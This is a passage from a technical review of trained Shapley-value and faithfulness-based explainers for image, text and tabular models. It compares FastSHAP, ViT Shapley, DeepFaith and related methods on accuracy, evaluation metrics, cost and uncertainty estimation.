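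Noise still makes training slower. Covert and colleagues prove this for a linear model and expect it to hold for neural networks. They also acknowledge that very noisy labels can make the approach fail, and that it is hard to predict how much computation the labels will need for a given accuracy. Each training image in a real dataset has a single noisy label, so the noise has to average out across similar images, and a network that memorised its labels would reproduce the noise.

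Their experiments used ImageNette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes, and a vision transformer that sees each photograph as 196 patches. They estimated labels with varying numbers of KernelSHAP samples per photograph and took a run with a million samples as the truth. Even with the noisiest labels, from just 512 samples, the trained explainer was much more accurate than the labels themselves. The explainers reached about the accuracy of KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples, although their labels used roughly a tenth as many. The approach also worked with labels from random orderings. Labels from SGD-Shapley, an estimator with a known bias, gave poor results, as the theory predicts. (KernelSHAP has some bias of its own with few samples, but it shrinks as the number grows and was evidently small enough here.)

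With the same total computing budget, the trained explainer had a lower error than separate KernelSHAP runs for datasets of 250 to 10,000 photographs. It was about as accurate as FastSHAP. Zhang and colleagues similarly found SimSHAP comparable to FastSHAP on the census, news and bankruptcy data.

This agreement should be expected. Zhang and colleagues describe FastSHAP as fitting Shapley values under an unusual measure of distance, which biases its results until the efficiency correction fixes them. But when training includes the correction, the errors sum to zero, so the term $b(\sum e_i)^2$ disappears and leaves $a$ times the ordinary squared distance to the Shapley values. FastSHAP and SimSHAP then have the same average objective, apart from a constant factor and an unavoidable additive constant.

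FastSHAP and SimSHAP still differ in how much noise a single sampled subset adds to training. In the two-feature game, one subset pulls a perfect FastSHAP explainer towards scores that are off by 0.05, and a perfect SimSHAP explainer towards scores that are off by 0.45. FastSHAP compares the measured output with the output its current scores predict, so only the effects of feature combinations remain as noise. This may be why SimSHAP needed more passes through the data to reach similar accuracy on tabular data, and more masks on images.

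### Vision transformers

*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) restored the efficiency correction for images, among other changes. Its method, ViT Shapley, trains one vision transformer to explain another. It removes a patch by blocking the classifier's attention to it, but once more than about a quarter of the patches were missing, an ordinary classifier's predictions drifted from those it made for the full image. Fine-tuning a surrogate on randomly masked images largely fixed this, and blanking patches then worked as well as blocking attention.

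The explainer also starts from an existing vision transformer, since training one from random weights is difficult. It outputs scores for all 196 patches and all classes in one pass.

Covert and colleagues prove that the loss limits the error of the scores, provided that they are efficient:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi(x,y;\theta)-\phi(v_{x,y})\| \le \sqrt{2H_{d-1}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta)-\mathcal{L}^*\big)}.$$

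$H_{d-1}$ is the sum $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac{1}{d-1}$, and $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss of the exact Shapley values. The bound agrees with the earlier expression for the loss, in which $a = 1/(2H_{d-1})$. The guarantee weakens only slowly as the number of features grows, with $2H_{d-1}$ about 11.7 for 196 patches. The bound shows that training pushes the explainer toward the exact Shapley values, but it can't be used to certify a finished explainer's accuracy, because computing $\mathcal{L}^*$ would require those values.

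Covert and colleagues found that ViT Shapley was as accurate as KernelSHAP with about 120,000 model evaluations per image. They also ran deletion and insertion tests on ImageNette and on MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays.

| Attribution | ImageNette deletion | ImageNette insertion | MURA deletion | MURA insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.691 | 0.985 | 0.307 | 0.971 |
| RISE | 0.860 | 0.977 | 0.573 | 0.957 |
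| Plain gradient | 0.808 | 0.950 | 0.537 | 0.890 |
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.847 | 0.849 |

The differences in deletion are large, especially on the X-rays. The fine-tuned classifier makes reasonable predictions for incomplete images, so strange inputs are less likely to explain these differences than in tests on an ordinary classifier. But the same classifier also supplied the value function used to train ViT Shapley, which gives it an advantage over methods based on gradients or attention.

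The results are more telling for classes that the classifier did not predict. The test correlates the scores of removed patches with the resulting change in the class's probability. ViT Shapley reached a correlation of 0.67. The best other method reached 0.29, and several were at about −0.67. Those several methods gave nearly the same map for every class, so they gave high scores to patches that lowered the probability of the class being explained. An explainer that only outlined the main object would have failed in the same way.

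### Text classifiers

The text results look much less favourable to FastSHAP. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) studied BERT classifiers on two tasks. The first is to decide whether a Yelp review is positive. The second, MNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

They first ran KernelSHAP several times on the same texts with different random seeds. With 200 samples, a common choice, the rankings of the words in a review had an average correlation of 0.16 between runs. The correlation rose to 0.37 with 2,000 samples and 0.63 with 8,000. It was lower for longer texts. A small squared difference between two runs did not guarantee similar rankings. With 25 samples, the squared difference rounded to zero, but the correlation was 0.04.

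To get a more stable reference, Yang and colleagues added the words of each text one by one in 25 random orders and recorded how the output changed with each word. This took about three minutes per review. They then trained a BERT-based explainer to reproduce these scores, using 25,000 reviews for one task and 9,815 precomputed examples for the other. The table shows how well each method's rankings correlated with the reference.

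| Method | Yelp | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| FastSHAP | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Explainer trained on reference scores | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Reference method with another seed | 0.84 | 0.75 |

Yang and colleagues attribute FastSHAP's low scores to limited memory. The language models took up so much memory that the researchers could use only small batches and 32 subsets per text, which they compare to learning from KernelSHAP with 32 samples.

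That comparison is a little misleading. FastSHAP's noise can average out across texts, as it does in stochastic amortization, because FastSHAP does not fit a separate set of scores to each text's 32 subsets. Jethani and colleagues got accurate results on tabular data using 32 to 64 subsets per input. But a long review has far more features than a table row, so 32 subsets give a much noisier gradient, and small batches add to the noise. The comparison shows that FastSHAP can be hard to train on long texts with limited memory, but it is weak evidence against the loss function. FastSHAP matched stochastic amortization on images when both had the same computing budget.

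The explainer trained on reference scores also had an advantage in the comparison, because the same estimator produced its training labels and the scores it was tested against. It still fell well short of KernelSHAP with 2,000 samples on MNLI. More labels would probably help, and Yang and colleagues note that their dataset for MNLI was small.

They also suggest using the explainer's output as a starting point and adding a few random orderings for the text at hand, which can catch rare words that the explainer missed. On Yelp, two orderings alone had a correlation of 0.52 with the reference, the explainer alone 0.61, and the combination 0.64. With five orderings, the combination was barely better than the orderings alone, at 0.71 against 0.69. (The published algorithm adds the explainer's scores to those from $m$ orderings but divides by $m$ instead of $m+1$. With two orderings this makes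 the scores about 1.5 times too large, although it leaves their ranking unchanged.)

All of these scores describe the classifier's output when a padding token replaces the missing words. Yang and colleagues didn't train the classifiers on such texts, and Hase and colleagues found that ordinary BERT models can respond to them erratically. Even stable Shapley values would reflect that behaviour.

### Models that predict with their own Shapley values

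*Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) removes the separate target model. Its network, ViaSHAP, outputs a score for every feature and adds the scores up to make its prediction. The training loss combines the usual prediction error with FastSHAP's squared error, using the network's own output on masked inputs as the value function. Because the scores always add up to the prediction, before any final conversion to a probability, no efficiency correction is necessary.

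A model that adds up scores can still be complex, since each score can depend on all the features. On 25 tabular datasets, a version of ViaSHAP performed about as well as leading methods for such data. Alkhatib and colleagues also report that ViaSHAP's explanations were significantly closer to the true Shapley values than FastSHAP's, on both tables and images.

However, FastSHAP and ViaSHAP are somewhat different kinds of explainer. FastSHAP has to explain a model that it can't change, whereas ViaSHAP, as published, trains a single set of parameters that determines both the scores and the outputs they have to match. ViaSHAP's training can therefore reduce the error either by improving the scores or by making the model's response to missing features easier to predict. This is useful when training a new model, whose explanations may be more accurate as a result, but it doesn't help an auditor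 with a finished classifier.

Other recent work keeps the explainer separate and extends it to new kinds of model. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) explains neural operators, which are networks that turn one function into another, such as an initial state into a later one. The input is a continuous function with no fixed list of features, so the explainer learns from Shapley values computed on grids of several resolutions. *FW-Shapley* (2025) trains a similar network for weighted Shapley values, which generalise the ordinary ones, and also uses it to estimate the value of individual training examples.

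*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) applies FastSHAP to models that answer questions about pictures, to measure how far they rely on language habits instead of the picture. An accurate KernelSHAP estimate can take thousands of runs of such a model per question. The explainer again shifts its scores so that they add up to the difference between the output with everything present and the output with everything removed. The first image experiments with FastSHAP did not include this shift.

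## Training directly on faithfulness scores

Several research groups have trained explainers on a faithfulness score, without relying on a definition of a good attribution such as Shapley values. Researchers otherwise use these scores to compare finished attributions. Schinagl and colleagues used the area under the deletion curve. Three more designs appeared in 2025 and 2026, and the explainer chooses the masks it learns from in only one of them.

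### A reward for keeping the right features

*Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer* (Pan, Moniz and Chawla, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high reward. Here the action is a choice of which features to keep. The explainer outputs the probability of keeping each feature, and these probabilities later serve as the attribution. One training step goes roughly as follows.

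1. Draw several masks at random from the explainer's probabilities. Five are enough, and ten gave no improvement.
2. Run the target model on each masked input. The reward for a mask is $f(m \odot x)/K_m$, the output for the class divided by the number of features kept.
3. Subtract the reward that a second network, trained alongside the explainer, predicts for this input.
4. Make the masks with a positive difference more likely and the others less likely, with a limit on how far the probabilities can move in one step.

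This network needs only the target model's outputs, so it can learn from a black box, unlike Dabkowski and Gal's. It is still a mask predictor, because its training masks come from its own probabilities.

Because the output is divided by the number of features, halving the mask raises the score as much as doubling the output does, as in Dabkowski and Gal's crop score. Unlike the crop score, this one has no minimum size, so one patch with a class probability of 0.05 scores the same as 18 patches with a probability of 0.9.

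Pan and colleagues derive the reward from a definition of attribution that covers all masks. The output for each mask is divided equally among the features it keeps, and each feature's attribution is the sum of its shares. The two-feature model from the previous section outputs 0.6 with only the first feature, 0.3 with only the second and 0.9 with both, so the first feature gets 0.6 + 0.45 = 1.05 and the second gets 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.75. But training maximises the average reward, and the rewards for the three masks are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.45. The average is highest when the first feature is always kept and the second never is, which gives scores of 1 and 0. The objective therefore favours the single best mask over the attribution it is supposed to approximate. A small bonus for randomness in the masks works against this.

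A regulariser compares the maps for different classes. It takes the geometric mean of the scores in each map, rescales these means to sum to 1 across the classes, and penalises their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target's predicted probabilities. The rescaled means are equivalent to a softmax over the average logarithms of the scores. If the target gives "golden retriever" a probability of 0.8 and "Siamese cat" 0.1, the geometric mean of the dog map should be eight times that of the cat map. Without this term, the explainer could not distinguish the dog from the cat in a photograph of both.

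The main test used a vision transformer and 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Pan and colleagues plotted the transformer's accuracy as they masked patches, starting with either the most or the least important. They also measured how well high-scoring patches overlapped with the objects' outlines.

| Explainer | Most important first (lower is better) | Least important first (higher is better) | Overlap with outlines |
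|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 1.3 million training images | 0.322 | 0.730 | 0.659 |
| Pan and colleagues, 50,000 training images | 0.357 | 0.689 | 0.469 |
| FastSHAP, 50,000 training images | 0.459 | 0.708 | 0.481 |
| AttLRP (relevance passed back through the transformer) | 0.365 | 0.709 | 0.652 |
| RISE | 0.504 | 0.723 | 0.302 |
| Random order | 0.635 | 0.579 | 0.324 |

With all the data, the explainer did best in every column. With the same 50,000 images as FastSHAP, it beat FastSHAP only in the first of these three columns. Pan and colleagues found FastSHAP too slow to train on the full dataset. RISE also had just 100 masks per image, while RISE's inventors used thousands. The regulariser matters a lot for the first column, where leaving it out raised the area from 0.322 to 0.390.

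### A correlation loss and filtered teachers

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, draw random sets of features, remove each set $I$ from the input and measure how much the target's output changes. They train a transformer to output scores $\phi_i(x)$ whose sums rise and fall with these changes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LC}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\; \tau\Big[\big(\textstyle\sum_{i\in I}\phi_i(x)\big)_I,\; \big(f(x)-f(x\setminus I)\big)_I\Big],$$

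where $\tau$ is a correlation. Unlike FastSHAP's squared error, a correlation ignores the size of the scores. On this loss, DeepFaith is a regression explainer, because the removals are random.

Training on this loss alone failed on ImageNet photographs, where the explainer's correlation on test images was −0.047. It worked much better on a health survey with eight features per person, where the correlation was 0.748, close to the complete method's 0.788. The number of random sets may explain the difference. Guo and colleagues drew 100 sets per person for the eight survey features but only ten per photograph for 196 patches, and ten measurements provide very little information about 196 scores.

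They therefore added existing attribution methods as teachers. For each photograph they ran 14 methods, discarded near-duplicate maps and scored the rest on ten faithfulness metrics. They kept a map only if it scored above roughly the bottom 13% on every metric. The explainer first learns to imitate these maps, and then training gradually shifts emphasis to the correlation loss. On retinal scans, the deletion area was 0.356 with both losses, 0.463 with imitation alone and 0.830 with the correlation loss alone.

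The correlation loss needs only the target's outputs, but some of the teachers, such as Grad-CAM, need access to its internals. An auditor who can see only the target's outputs would have to leave those teachers out. Once trained, the explainer no longer uses the target.

Guo and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for using this loss. They show that if one set of scores gives the highest correlation for every possible collection of removals, its ranking is also the best possible on deletion, insertion and four other metrics. In the 2025 paper, they assume that such scores exist. In slides for the later conference version, *Learning for Highly Faithful Explainability*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2026) present this as proved.

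Redundant features can prevent any one set of scores from being best on all ten metrics. Suppose two features are copies of each other and a third is weaker. Removing one copy changes nothing, while removing the third feature lowers the output by 0.1, with or without one of the copies. Removing both copies lowers it by 0.6. With two removals, the correlation is 1 if the scores put them in the right order and −1 if not. To order the single removals correctly, the third feature must score higher than either copy. The double removals share one copy, so ordering them correctly requires the other copy to score higher than the third feature. No scores can meet both requirements. An explainer trained for all ten metrics may therefore have to do worse on some to do better on others.

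DeepFaith's results look like a good compromise between the metrics. Guo and colleagues ranked the methods on each metric for 12 combinations of dataset and target model. DeepFaith had the best average rank on all 12, though it tied with other methods on the two that used news articles. Its average ranks ranged from 1.8 to 4.4. In the abstract of *Learning for Highly Faithful Explainability*, they write that DeepFaith beats all earlier methods on all faithfulness metrics, but if it did, its average rank would always be 1. On ImageNet with a ResNet50, for example, DeepFaith had the best insertion score, 0.577, but its deletion score of 0.106 was worse than the 0.078 of Integrated Gradients.

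Some of the competitors also had little chance. Guo and colleagues gave LIME and KernelSHAP ten samples per input, far fewer than KernelSHAP needs.

### Predicting ablation effects from attention

The third design explains models that reason about a picture in writing before they answer. In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) aim to show which parts of the picture each reasoning step depends on while the model is still writing. They divide the picture into 16 to 128 regions of similar content. They remove a region by blocking the model's attention to it in every layer, and measure the effect as the drop in the log-probability of the text the model wrote.

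Attention weights alone predict these effects poorly, but they contain useful information. For each region $k$, Kang and colleagues record the average attention it receives from each head. A model with 32 layers and 36 attention heads per layer has 1,152 heads, so this gives a list of 1,152 numbers, $\mathbf{f}_k$. The estimator multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results, so the region's score is $\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{f}_k$. The learned weights are the same for every picture. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) introduced this idea for text.

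To learn the weights, Kang and colleagues took 2,000 examples, drew 32 random masks for each, and ran the model with the masked regions blocked. For each mask, the estimator adds the scores of the visible regions and subtracts those of the blocked ones. Training maximises the Pearson correlation between these totals and the measured effects across the 32 masks. Since Pearson correlation is unaffected by constant shifts or scaling, summing the scores of the visible regions alone would give the same result. The published formula uses the drop in log-probability as the effect. Taken literally, that would give the most influential regions the lowest scores, so the sign must differ in practice.

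The estimator doesn't choose its training masks, and it has far less freedom than the other two explainers because it has about a thousand weights and can't draw a new pattern on the picture. But it needs access to the model's internals, both to block attention during training and to read the attention weights afterwards.

Kang and colleagues tested the estimator on four models and five kinds of task. Their first metric, the linear datamodeling score, is the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects. On Qwen3-VL, the estimator scored 0.72, against 0.71 for the best slower method and 0.40 for plain attention. The second metric is the drop in log-probability after blocking the five highest-scoring regions. The estimator scored 1.00 on this metric, against 0.99 for the best alternative. It tied with the best alternatives on both metrics but took 0.024 seconds per ten tokens of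 text, while the slower methods took about two or three seconds.

Random scores got a correlation of 0.31 on the first metric, not the expected zero, probably because the metric, as defined in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, compares random masks, not single regions. If all scores are positive, a mask that leaves more regions visible has a higher total score, and the model usually also gives its text a higher probability. Any positive scores benefit from this, so 0.72 is less impressive than it looks.

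An estimator trained on one kind of task loses accuracy on others. One trained on mathematics scored 0.54 on documents, compared with 0.70 for one trained on documents. Training on a mixture solved this. A harder problem is that Kang and colleagues trained only on examples that the model answered correctly, but then used the estimator to compare successful and failed reasoning. They found that attributions shifted between regions more when the reasoning failed, but also that the estimator's predictions became less accurate in failed cases after about a fifth of the reasoning. Some of the extra shifting could therefore be due to estimator error.

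### What the best possible deletion order looks like

All three groups evaluate their explainers partly on the quantity they trained them on, or one very close to it, so a good result shows that the training worked. Whether it also shows that the explanations are good depends on what the highest-scoring explanations look like, which researchers can learn by searching for them directly.

In *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, Wang and Wang (2024) searched for the order of patches with the best deletion score for each image. Finding the exact optimum is too hard in general, so their method, TRACE, starts with some order, swaps pairs of patches, and mostly keeps swaps that improve the score. With 16 patches, they could also try every possible set of deleted patches to find a limit that no order can beat, and TRACE nearly reached it.

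Wang and Wang measured the gap between two curves, one for deleting the least important patches first and one for deleting the most important first. With 49 patches, a ResNet-18 and zero fill, TRACE scored 31.7, while the best of eight existing methods scored 16.2. All eight were far below the achievable score, so an explainer trained on it could raise it a lot, but we wouldn't know whether its explanations had improved too.

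They then optimised only the usual deletion score, which is measured by removing the most important patches first. Deleting the patches ranked least important also made the prediction fall quickly, so those patches mattered too. With small patches, the maps were mostly noise. The search had apparently found deletions that made the image unlike the network's training images, which lowers the class probability without removing much evidence for the class. Random deletions support this reading, since many small holes reduced the prediction faster than a few large ones covering the same share of the image.

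The order optimised for deleting the least important patches first was much better, and it also did well in the usual deletion test. Optimising the gap between the curves gave an order that did only slightly worse in either direction. Wang and Wang therefore advise researchers to delete large patches, and either to start with the least important ones or to use the gap. They prove that starting with the least important patches is equivalent to the usual insertion test.

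They also conclude that the fill hardly matters with large patches, partly because TRACE's best scores were similar with zeros, average colours and blur. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the scores could be similar even if different patches came first under each fill.

Wang and Wang call TRACE the principled explanation of feature deletion and recommend it as an explanation method, but they also ask whether an order optimised in this way is the explanation people want. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues warn in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that the optimised sequences maximise the change in the prediction rather than serving to reflect the model's behaviour. The evidence clearly supports them for the usual deletion score with small patches. An order that works in both directions with large patches is harder to dismiss, because it at least correctly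 describes how the model responds to that fill.

The insertion score has similar problems. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, optimised it directly for each image. On ImageNet with ResNet50, they reached an insertion score of 0.849, against 0.566 for the best existing method, but their deletion score of 0.207 was the worst in the comparison. The optimiser also produced attributions for 97% of completely black images, where there is nothing to explain.

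### Possible remedies

One remedy is to optimise several metrics at once. Wang and Wang's combined order shows that this can help, because tricks that improve one curve often damage the other. DeepFaith uses ten metrics, but all of them run the target model on masked inputs, so a teacher map could pass all ten filters just because the target responds strangely to missing patches.

Regularisation restricts which solutions the optimiser can reach. Zhang and McMillan blocked updates that would switch on neurons that the original image leaves inactive. The insertion score fell to 0.626, still the best apart from the unrestricted version, while the deletion score improved to 0.093 and attributions for black images almost disappeared. A black image activates few of the neurons that respond to objects, so the restriction nearly guarantees that its attributions will disappear. A different restriction,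 which only stopped active neurons from being suppressed, worked on ResNet50 but still produced attributions for 95% of black images with VGG16. Pan and colleagues' regulariser instead ties the overall level of each map to the predicted probabilities, but does not prevent masks that exploit unusual inputs.

The most direct check is a metric that played no part in training.

| Explainer | Test | Use in training |
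|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Least important patches first | Close to the reward |
| Pan and colleagues | Most important patches first | Not rewarded, but same target and masking |
| Pan and colleagues | Overlap with object outlines | None |
| Guo and colleagues | Ten faithfulness metrics | All ten filter the teachers, and several closely match the loss |
| Kang and colleagues | Correlation with measured effects | Nearly the objective |
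| Kang and colleagues | Blocking the top five regions | Not the objective, but same target and masking |
| Kang and colleagues | Overlap with object outlines | None |

Pan et al. and Kang et al. each use at least one independent metric, while Guo et al. use none. DeepFaith's test inputs were not in the explainer's training data, which rules out memorised explanations but not bias in the metrics.

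Pan and colleagues' explainer gained most on a test that its reward did not include. It led the next-best method by 0.043 when they removed the most important patches first, but by only 0.007 when they removed the least important first, a test closer to what it learned. This is evidence against the idea that it merely memorised its own metric. But Wang and Wang found the test with the larger gain easiest to exploit, and the explainer learned from the same unusual masked images that the test uses.

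Comparing explanations with object outlines avoids this problem because it involves no masked images, but the overlap measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. AttLRP, which involves no training on masks, also scored within 0.007 of Pan and colleagues' explainer on this measure. An independent test of faithfulness would need to remove features and measure the effect with a different model, such as one retrained on masked inputs. None of the three groups ran such a test.

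## Counting the cost and catching errors on single inputs

How soon a trained explainer pays for itself depends on the method it replaces. Jethani and colleagues timed FastSHAP on the small images of CIFAR-10. Training took 694 minutes, after which 1,000 explanations took 0.04 minutes. KernelSHAP took 460 minutes per 1,000 images, plus 362 minutes to train the surrogate that supplied its value function. Both methods involve training here, so the numerator of the break-even formula is the difference between the two training times:

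$$n = \frac{694-362}{460-0.04}\times 1000 \approx 720.$$

Grad-CAM needs no training and took 0.38 minutes per 1,000 images. FastSHAP saves time overall only after $694/(0.38-0.04)\times 1000$, or about two million, images, and CIFAR-10 has 60,000. Speed alone therefore doesn't justify training FastSHAP when Grad-CAM is an option, but Grad-CAM requires access to the network's internals and doesn't estimate Shapley values.

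The first figure depends on whether the 694 minutes include training FastSHAP's own surrogate. Jethani and colleagues say that the training times cover "the surrogate and/or explainer models", but they give no breakdown. This most naturally means that FastSHAP's time includes both, which leaves 332 minutes for the explainer. If it covers only the explainer, FastSHAP's total rises to 1,056 minutes, and the break-even point roughly doubles to 1,510 images against KernelSHAP and becomes 3.1 million against Grad-CAM.

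Napolitano and Cagliero (2026), in *LightningSHAP*, timed the same methods again. The table gives minutes, with explanation times per 1,000 images.

| | CIFAR-10, first timings | CIFAR-10, 2026 timings | ImageNette, 2026 timings |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP, training | 694 | 723 | 114 |
| KernelSHAP, training | 362 | 341 | 41 |
| FastSHAP, explaining | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| KernelSHAP, explaining | 460 | 98 | 132 |
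| Grad-CAM, explaining | 0.38 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Break-even with KernelSHAP | 720 images | 3,900 images | 560 images |
| Break-even with Grad-CAM | 2.0 million | 890,000 | 120,000 |

Training times on CIFAR-10 barely changed, but KernelSHAP ran almost five times faster, so the break-even point rose from 720 images to 3,900. A published break-even point is therefore only a rough guide for anyone using different hardware, software or sampling settings.

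Training an explainer may never save time on small tables. On the census data, Napolitano and Cagliero needed 1,723 seconds to train FastSHAP, while computing exact Shapley values took 66 seconds per 1,000 rows. FastSHAP therefore saves time only after about 26,000 rows, more than the 20,838 it trained on, and its scores are still approximate. Compared with an improved version of KernelSHAP that took 6 seconds per 1,000 rows, it saves time only after about 280,000 rows.

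The explainer also has to be retrained whenever the target model changes. If a company retrains its fraud detector every month, the time saved on explanations has to make up for the explainer's training time within that month. Napolitano and Cagliero designed LightningSHAP for this situation. It replaces the surrogate and the explainer with a single network, whose scores must add up to reasonable predictions for masked inputs. Training took 25% to 61% less time than with FastSHAP on eight of ten tables, but about 50% more on the two smallest. In a simulation of network intrusion detection with daily retraining, training and explaining together took up to 70% less time than with FastSHAP.

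Break-even points compare only time and assume the methods are equally accurate. Covert and colleagues compared the errors of both approaches under the same computing budget. Separate KernelSHAP runs used 2,440 samples per image. The trained explainer's labels used 2,257, and training used the remaining 7.5% of the budget, equivalent to 183 samples per image. The explainer had lower error on the images it had trained on, so it can benefit someone who only needs to explain a fixed collection.

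### Errors that an average hides

*Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) includes a restaurant review that a language model classified as negative. The review calls the pizza "better than most chain pizza" but "not amazing on the cheese". A slow estimate of the Shapley values gave "not amazing" as a reason for the negative prediction. The trained explainer missed that phrase and highlighted "Better than". Its mean squared error on this review was 0.31, nearly three times its average of 0.11 across reviews.

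A low average error can hide many such cases. If an explainer has an error of 0.01 on 98% of inputs and 0.50 on the rest, its average error is only about 0.02, even though one person in 50 gets a badly wrong explanation.

Errors are more likely on rare inputs because the training loss is itself an average. A group that makes up 1% of the training data contributes about 1% of the loss, so learning what is special about that group reduces the loss only slightly. The survey *Efficient XAI Techniques* (2023) describes the same trade-off, in which a trained explainer learns the general distribution of explanations instead of concentrating on one input, which may reduce their quality. Inputs that have shifted since training, such as a census row from a later decade, may not be represented in the loss at all. FastSHAP's efficiency correction does not reveal these errors, because it makes the scores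 add up to the right total even when the explainer divides that total wrongly.

*Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers indirect evidence about unfamiliar inputs. It uses a random forest to estimate epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from having too little relevant data. On tabular datasets on wine, dry beans and rice, the researchers added small amounts of noise to each input and checked whether SHAP still ranked the features in the same order. The rankings were most stable at low uncertainty and much less stable at high uncertainty. SHAP explained each input separately, so the result doesn't measure a trained explainer's error. But if the correct scores change quickly around unfamiliar inputs, a network has more to learn there and fewer examples to learn from.

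### Bootstrap ensembles in CXPlain

Schwab and Karlen estimate the uncertainty of CXPlain's scores by training several explainers on slightly different data. From $N$ training inputs they draw $N$ at random with replacement, so some inputs appear several times and about 37% not at all. They train one explainer on each of $M$ such samples. For a new input, they run all $M$ explainers and take the median score for each feature. They use the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of a feature's scores as its uncertainty.

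For example, five explainers might give one block of pixels scores of 0.28, 0.30, 0.31, 0.33 and 0.35, and another block 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.22 and 0.40. The intervals are about 0.06 and 0.34 wide, so the second block's median score of 0.10 is much less trustworthy.

Schwab and Karlen tested the method on 100 new images of handwritten digits, using the 2.5% of pixels whose removal had the largest effect on the classifier's log odds. A pixel with the third-largest effect that the explainer ranks tenth has a rank error of 7. The width of the interval correlated with this error significantly better than random uncertainty values did, even with only five explainers, and the correlation was significantly higher with 100 explainers than with five ($p < 0.001$ for both comparisons). They plot the correlations but report only their significance, not their values, and random values are an easy baseline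 to beat. The test also compares pixels within an image, so it doesn't show that the intervals identify which images have bad explanations.

The ensemble requires training $M$ explainers, although they can share precomputed targets. Explaining one image with 100 explainers takes 100 forward passes, about half the 197 needed to measure the effects directly when the label is available, so five explainers seem more sensible.

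A narrow interval also doesn't guarantee a correct score. All the explainers in the ensemble have the same architecture and learn from the same kind of targets, so they can make the same mistake. For instance, CXPlain's problem with redundant features affects every one of them.

### Selective explanations

Monteiro Paes and colleagues use uncertainty to decide which inputs deserve a slower explanation. Their procedure has four steps.

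1. Train an explainer on inexpensive estimates of the Shapley values, from 12 random orderings of the features.
2. Build an uncertainty measure. One option is to train 20 explainers with different random seeds and average the variance of their scores over the features. The other is to train a small network to predict the squared difference between the explainer's scores and a sampled estimate.
3. Choose the share of inputs, $\alpha$, that will keep the fast explanation, and set the threshold so that this share of a separate calibration set falls below it.
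4. For a new input below the threshold, return the explainer's scores. Above it, compute a sampled estimate and return a weighted average of the two, with weight $\lambda$ on the explainer.

A computing budget can determine $1-\alpha$, the share of inputs that get the slow estimate. If the slow estimate takes $n$ runs of the target model and the explainer's pass counts as one run, each input takes $1+(1-\alpha)n$ runs on average. For a census row with 12 features, a slow estimate from 12 random orderings takes 145 runs, so a budget of 30 runs per person on average allows slow estimates for 20% of people.

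A weighted average of the explainer's output and the sampled estimate can have a lower error than either one. For example, if the explainer's squared error is 0.04, the sampled estimate's is 0.12, and the two errors are uncorrelated, the best weight on the explainer is $0.12/(0.04+0.12)=0.75$. The average then has a squared error of $0.75^2\times 0.04+0.25^2\times 0.12=0.03$.

In practice nobody knows these errors in advance, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues group calibration inputs by uncertainty and choose the $\lambda$ for each group that brings the average closest to a second sampled estimate. The second estimate can be noisy, because unrelated noise averages out over many inputs, as it does with noisy training labels, but it must come from a separate run. If the same run supplied both estimates, the average would match it perfectly at $\lambda=0$, and calibration would give the explainer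 no weight.

They tested the method on 4,000 inputs from each of four datasets. Two are tabular (the census data and online news articles), and two are text (Yelp reviews and Toxigen, whose texts are to be classified as toxic or not). KernelSHAP supplied the reference scores, run to convergence on the tabular datasets and with about 8,000 model runs per text on the others. Computing the reference scores took 20 hours for the Yelp reviews alone. The table shows the explainer's mean squared error when the uncertainty measure selects half the inputs. The last column is calculated from the other two.

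| Dataset | All inputs | Half with low uncertainty | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| News | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| Yelp | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Toxigen | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.057 |

On the census and Toxigen data, the error in the uncertain half is about eight times that in the certain half, so the measure clearly separates good explanations from bad ones. The two halves differ much less on the news data. On both text datasets, selecting with the small network that predicts errors worked almost as well as selecting by the true errors.

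On the news and Toxigen data, the sampled estimates were worse than the explainer's scores, so replacing the scores with the estimates raised the error. Averaging the two still lowered it. On Yelp, computing slow estimates for 20% of the reviews was enough to give the worst 4% of explanations a better rank correlation with the reference than the worst 10% had before.

These gains start from a weak explainer, however, and a better one would leave less room for improvement. The text explainer was a linear function of the language model's internal word vectors, trained on 2,000 examples. Its rank correlation with the reference on Yelp was about 0.2, and using slow estimates for 20% of the reviews raised it to just over 0.3. The reference is also uncertain, since KernelSHAP's rankings for Yelp reviews still vary considerably between runs of this length.

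The network that predicts errors is trained on a squared difference that includes the sampled estimate's error as well as the explainer's. It can therefore flag an input because sampling is noisy for it, and a slow estimate helps least on such inputs. The threshold also assumes that new inputs resemble the calibration set. When they do not, the procedure may send far more inputs to the slow method than planned, or miss bad explanations if the uncertainty measure does not reflect the change. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test image classifiers.

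### Spot checks against a slow estimator

The simplest remedy is to recompute a sample of explanations slowly and compare.

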